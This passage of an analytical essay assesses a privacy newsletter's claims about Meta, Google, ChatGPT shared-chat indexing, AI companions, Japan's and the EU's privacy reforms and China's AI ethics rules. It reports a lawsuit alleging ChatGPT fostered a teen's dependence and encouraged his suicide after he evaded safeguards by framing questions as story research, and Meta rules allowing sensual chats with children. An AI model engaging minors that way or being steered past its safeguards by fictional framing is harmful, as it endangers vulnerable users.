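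The suspension of training on adults' data lasted about two months. Brazil then allowed Meta to train on these data by default, with a better opt-out, much as in Europe. The authority left the question of whether Meta could lawfully rely on legitimate interest to its main inspection, which was still open when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote. It was also unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilian data before the order and, if so, what would happen to those data. Jarovsky was wrong that nothing would change, unless she meant only that Meta would go on using most adults' posts.

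"Everything" was too broad even in June 2024, since the policy she had just quoted excluded private messages between friends and family. Plaintiffs in a proposed class action in Illinois accuse Meta of illegally taking facial data from Facebook and Instagram photos to train AI. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta wants the judge to dismiss the case, partly because the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos. Tomas would face the same obstacle, because only Meta knows which pictures it used.

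### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Edition 108 also covered a noyb complaint against Google, and in this case the company had asked for consent. Privacy Sandbox was a set of tools meant to replace third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites. In one of these tools, Chrome itself tracked which sites a person visited and assigned the person to advertising topics, such as "Parenting" or "Student Loans & College Financing", from a list of almost 500 at launch. A website could then request a visitor's topics from the browser and show matching advertisements.

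noyb's objection was to how Google presented the choice. It told users that they were turning on a "privacy feature", so they could believe that Chrome would now protect them from tracking when they were agreeing to a new form of it. noyb wanted Google to disclose how many people had agreed and the results of any tests comparing different wordings, because a company that relies on consent has to prove that the consent is valid.

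Jarovsky quoted the complaint at length and added no analysis, but her heading, "Dark patterns on Google's Privacy Sandbox", presented noyb's allegation as fact. Her 2022 paper would have supported a fuller argument. A person who misunderstands the question has not given informed consent, and her definition of dark patterns doesn't require proof that Google meant to mislead anyone.

Google replied that the tools protected privacy better than third-party cookies. That may be true, but it does not answer the complaint, because a user can agree to the less intrusive system without understanding that it tracks them. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire the topics tool and most of the rest of Privacy Sandbox, citing low adoption. The complaint does not appear to have led to a published decision on whether the consent was valid.

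## Chatbot conversations, children and changes to privacy law, 2025–2026

In July 2025, Jarovsky warned on X that people were unknowingly making their ChatGPT conversations public and searchable on Google. This again raised the issue of whether a click proves that someone understood what they were being asked.

Jarovsky may not have found the problem herself. Belanger (2025), in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, credits Fast Company, which reported on 30 July that thousands of conversations were appearing in Google's results. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, cites the same report. It is unclear whether she posted before or after it.

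### How shared chats reached Google

Conversations with ChatGPT are private by default. To show one to a friend, a user could press "share", which put it on a public page with its own link. The pop-up window also had a checkbox that made the chat "discoverable", meaning that search engines could list it. *Mining the Index*, by the security company Pangea, quotes OpenAI's assurance that shared links do not appear in search results by default, but ticking the box allowed them to appear. Because the links all followed the same format, anyone could then search Google for all of them.

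One researcher scraped nearly 100,000 of these conversations. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, they included alleged non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts, users' attempts to understand their relationships, and many requests for LinkedIn posts. The pages did not name the users, but some described friends and relatives so specifically that a reader might have identified the user.

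OpenAI first said that its labelling was "sufficiently clear", but by 1 August it had removed the option. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" with "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". Cyber Daily's *12455 ChatGPT conversations are being indexed by Google* reports that Google said it did not control the indexing of these pages.

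The checkbox meets the GDPR's standard for consent fairly well, because ticking it was a clear act and people could share a link without it. The design also complied with Article 25, which bars companies from opening personal data by default to an indefinite number of people without some action by the person concerned. But users may not have been informed. Fast Company suggested that some ticked the box because they thought they had to do so to send the chat to a friend. This would count as "mislead" in Jarovsky's classification of dark patterns, whatever OpenAI intended.

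The numbers don't show how common the mistake was. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so the 100,000 chats came from at most one user in 7,000, but most users never shared a chat. A more useful figure would be the proportion of people sharing a chat who also ticked the box. If nearly all of them did, the label probably confused them. Stuckey's admission is better evidence than the size of the dataset for Jarovsky's claim that users acted "unknowingly".

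Even a user who fully understood the box could consent only for themselves. Someone who ticks it for a ChatGPT conversation about whether to leave a husband who drinks also publishes the husband's health information without his consent. Consent fails for the same reason when people appear in their friends' Facebook photos.

Removing the option did not delete existing copies of the chats. 404 Media noted that the chats it cited were still on ChatGPT's website. Its later article, *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*, reported that a researcher had found shared conversations with several companies' chatbots on the Internet Archive.

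In August 2026, shared conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude also appeared on Google, reportedly including home addresses and private keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Schneier, 2026, *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*). Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no directory of chats, that nobody can guess the links, and that people who share a conversation make it public.

That describes the mechanism accurately but leaves out what the company could do. A web page can carry a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines to leave it out of their results. Snyk, another security company, traces earlier incidents with Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 and 2024 to missing noindex tags or crawler exclusions, and adds that Google corrected them. By 2026 developers had good reason to know that people treat a link as a private message.

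### AI companions and the data they collect

AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, encourage users to disclose the kind of intimate details that shared chats expose by accident. In edition 283, "Governing AI Companions", which is for paying subscribers, Jarovsky talks to Raffaele Ciriello, who studies information systems at the University of Sydney, and Jessica Szczuka, a psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, about their new papers.

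One of these papers is probably the study by Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*. It describes companions such as Replika and Character.AI as systems with lasting personalities that express affection and remember what users have told them. The paper rejects the stereotype of the socially deficient user. It argues that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and that people usually know they are talking to software but still find the exchange meaningful.

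If so, reminding users that they are talking to an AI, a popular remedy, may achieve little. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires apps to give minors this reminder every three hours and to suggest a break, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Suggesting a break might help. Most users already know they are talking to an AI, although younger children may be less sure of it than the adults in the research.

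Fraser and his co-authors sort the new rules into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep users, especially children, away from harmful material. Relational measures deal with unhealthy attachment, and accountability measures make companies assess and answer for risks. They rate Australia's code as strong on access and accountability but needing more relational measures. They consider OpenAI's own policies the world's best on relationships but weak on transparency and accountability.

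The paper mainly proposes a general duty of care. A law that lists particular harms will miss the ones nobody foresaw, and companies that control intimacy for many people also gain a way to control those who depend on it. The objection is that companies would not know what an open-ended duty requires until a court decides. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by adding a few specific duties, which the paper also supports.

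These protections can reduce privacy. To keep a 15-year-old out of a romantic role-play, an app must know that she is 15, so it must either ask for proof or infer her age from her behaviour. OpenAI has chosen to work towards age prediction. Detecting that she has become dependent on the app also requires some analysis of what she writes. Privacy lawyers normally praise companies for collecting less data, but this can make it harder to find out who has been harmed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a platform that held no age data and so could not confirm whether children had taken part in sexual role-play.

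The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, analysed five of the most popular companion apps and counted 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of human-like design. It concluded that the likely aims included increasing engagement and personal disclosures, and that the apps' policies left out key information about data protection. The total depends on what the researchers counted as one pattern, and they inferred the companies' aims. Jarovsky's definition of dark patterns would cover designs that draw out personal disclosures, whatever the companies intended.

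Browning, a scholar cited in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026), argues that AI companion companies have inadequate security and sell users' information for targeted advertising. He acknowledges that lawsuits have pushed some of them to strengthen protections. Data protection authorities had noticed the problem early. Italy's regulator barred Replika from gathering user data over breaches of the GDPR, and South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT* described this as a sign that the regulation could be a "potent foe" for new chatbots.

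### Children, and what the companies answered

University of Technology Sydney (2026) notes that an Australian regulator's report found 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or a general assistant, but only 8%, about 200,000 children, had used a companion. Most of the 79% had therefore used only general assistants. Children can still confide in these, and one in five children who had used either kind of chatbot reported daily conversations for advice on matters such as health, feelings and life's difficulties.

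Meta's chatbots showed how a general product can become a companion. On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). The next day US senator Josh Hawley ordered the company to preserve its records. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he wrote that Meta had confirmed the reports and had retracted the rules only after they became public.

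Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the company's earlier guidelines had been inadequate and announced interim changes. Teenagers would be able to talk only to characters built for education and creativity, and would lose access to others such as "Step Mom", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

OpenAI has contested the main case against it, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it and then encouraged his suicide, and that OpenAI designed it defectively and gave no proper warning, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) notes that the case prompted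 an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission.

In November OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use. It said that he was a minor without parental consent, that he had got round its safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The family's lawyer called this response "disturbing", according to the Substack essay *Objection ChatGPT mentioned suicide*. The referrals show that a safeguard worked as designed, but also that the system repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued.

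Fraser and his co-authors treat such deaths as warnings that reveal how serious harm can happen, not as proof that chatbots generally cause it. They estimate that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week, based on an OpenAI figure of 0.15% and about 800 million users. They describe the 0.15% as a share of interactions, but the calculation works only if it is a share of users. Either way, the figure measures how many people in distress turn to ChatGPT, and many of them would have been in distress without it.

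Others besides Adam Raine's parents have sued. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI and Character.AI both strengthened their safety policies amid multiple lawsuits alleging harm to mental health. Meanwhile, smaller apps have picked up Character.AI's former users. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented a bereaved mother against Character.AI, told the Bureau that this was "a race to the bottom".

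### Japan's amendment and the claim of a wider erosion

Jarovsky's 2026 editions discuss privacy as part of a larger argument about how societies should govern AI. The newsletter's stated aim is to keep "pro-human policies, rules, and rights" at the forefront, and in edition 284 she argues that generative AI has already created three divides in society. Only paying subscribers can read edition 286, "The AI Wave Reaches Privacy Law", but its public summary on Reletter describes Japan as the latest country to amend its privacy law to foster AI. According to the summary, countries that undo digital rights "might be opening the door" to a broader erosion of fundamental rights.

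She probably published this in about mid-April 2026 rather than June, when the amendment was still a bill. Japan enacted it on 10 July.

Japanese privacy law relies less than the GDPR on a legal basis for each use. It mainly regulates whether companies keep to their stated purpose and when they may pass data to others. IAPP's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* identifies a new concept, "statistical processing", as the most significant change. The term covers analysis that extracts trends or general characteristics from large volumes of data, leaves out information about individuals and poses little risk to their rights.

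The amendment relaxes the consent requirement for such work. Its most disputed part concerned sensitive data. *Japan AI data debate puts privacy in political spotlight* (Sakamaki, 2026) describes an unusually heated parliamentary debate in late June, in which opposition members demanded stronger safeguards.

The definition matters because a developer could use hospital records to learn that one symptom often precedes another, which is a trend, or to train a language model that can later reproduce a patient's history, which is information about an individual. A developer that wants the exemption for generative AI would have to deal with this memorisation, which also makes it hard to call a trained model anonymous in Europe. The scope of the exemption depends largely on how strictly Japan's regulator interprets "low risk".

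Hisashi Matsumoto, Japan's minister for digital transformation, called existing privacy law "a very big obstacle" to AI adoption and wanted the country to be the easiest place in the world to develop AI apps, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy relaying The Register's reporting. This supports Jarovsky's account of the government's motive.

Her phrase "undoing digital rights" fits the law as a whole less well. Mondaq's *Japan* lists financial penalties, new protection for biometric data and for children under 16, and wider exceptions for statistics and AI, all taking effect in stages through 2028. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, also lists duties for companies that process data on behalf of others, and advises firms that use the new exceptions to prepare public disclosures. The same law may therefore protect a 15-year-old who confides in a companion app and free a research company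 from asking a hospital for consent forms.

The penalties can leave data misuse profitable. *Japan relaxes privacy laws to make AI development easy*, a news report reposted on a privacy forum, describes fines equal to the profit from the misuse. If a company makes ¥100 million by misusing data and the regulator catches half of all such cases, the average fine across all cases is ¥50 million, half the profit. Unlike these fines, the GDPR's ceiling of 4% of global revenue does not depend on the company's gain. The news report also says organisations need not tell people about leaks that pose little risk to them. MLex's *Japan proposes looser data privacy law to support AI* reports that the government also put class actions on hold, leaving people without a way to sue together.

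Jarovsky was right that Japan overall made it easier to use data for AI, but her summary leaves out that it also made abusing data somewhat riskier.

### The EU's proposed changes

The EU's proposals better support her image of a wave. The legitimate-interest rule for AI that member governments backed in October 2026 began as a European Commission proposal. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) explains that the proposal, dated 19 November 2025, made the rule subject to safeguards. The rule would be Article 88c of the GDPR. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a second provision, Article 9(2)(k), which would add an exception to the ban on using sensitive data.

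In *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects that legitimate interest was meant for limited cases. In a February 2026 opinion, summarised in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor saw no need for the new basis. If lawmakers kept it, the two bodies wanted more transparency and clearer rules on the balancing assessment and the right to object.

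If the regulators are right, Article 88c would mostly confirm what a developer can already do when it passes the three-step test. The exception for sensitive data could change more. The Cologne judges who allowed Meta's AI training had to stretch an old ruling on search engines to cover people whose health or beliefs appear in someone else's post. With an explicit exception, later courts would not need to do that, and those people would lose one of their better arguments.

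Neither Japan nor the EU has yet shown the broader erosion of rights that Jarovsky fears. Data protection is itself a fundamental right in the EU, so weakening it would already be a loss, but her claim is about the effect on other rights. That effect is plausible because data on health, religion or politics can be used to discriminate, but the claim needs an example in which a privacy exception made for AI led to such harm. Her warning is reasonable because she wrote only that this "might" happen.

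### China's rules as a model of governance

In edition 285, published three days before the edition on Japan, Jarovsky gave China as an unexpected example of good governance. The edition's summary calls the country's approach to AI ethics "more comprehensive, structured, and pragmatic" than anything now in the United States or the EU.

China's industry ministry (MIIT) published a draft of its *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) for comment. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI must set up ethics committees, or send their projects to an outside review centre if they lack the expertise. Developers submit their technical plans and data sources before a project starts. Projects that could affect public opinion or people's psychological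 behaviour, or that involve highly automated decisions, also undergo a government-led expert review.

A companion chatbot would probably fall into that last group. Reviewers would see where its data came from before any teenager used it, whereas the Raine case reached a court only after a death. Digital Watch's *China sets standards for AI ethics review and algorithm accountability* also stresses that the rules turn principles such as fairness and human well-being into technical checks, which is a good reason to call the system structured and pragmatic.

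Jarovsky also approvingly cited China's draft rules on human-like AI, released in the last days of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the rules target addiction and other psychological harm, moving beyond China's early focus on controlling internet content. According to Scientific American, the draft would bar chatbots that engage users emotionally from encouraging suicide or self-harm and from producing gambling-related, obscene or violent material. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* now describes rules on such services as part of the country's regulatory framework.

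The comparison with Europe is less one-sided than the summary suggests, because Europe has put some of what China calls ethics into binding law. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment before a company uses personal data in ways likely to create a high risk, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Jarovsky has a point about the present, though, because the EU has postponed those AI Act duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

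A harder objection is that a government that examines every project likely to affect public opinion can stop chatbots that help people criticise it, as well as manipulative ones. The value of review before launch depends on whether developers and the public can challenge the decision. Jarovsky's warning about fundamental rights in edition 286 applies here as much as in Japan. A European version of the Chinese system would need independent reviewers and a right of appeal to the courts.
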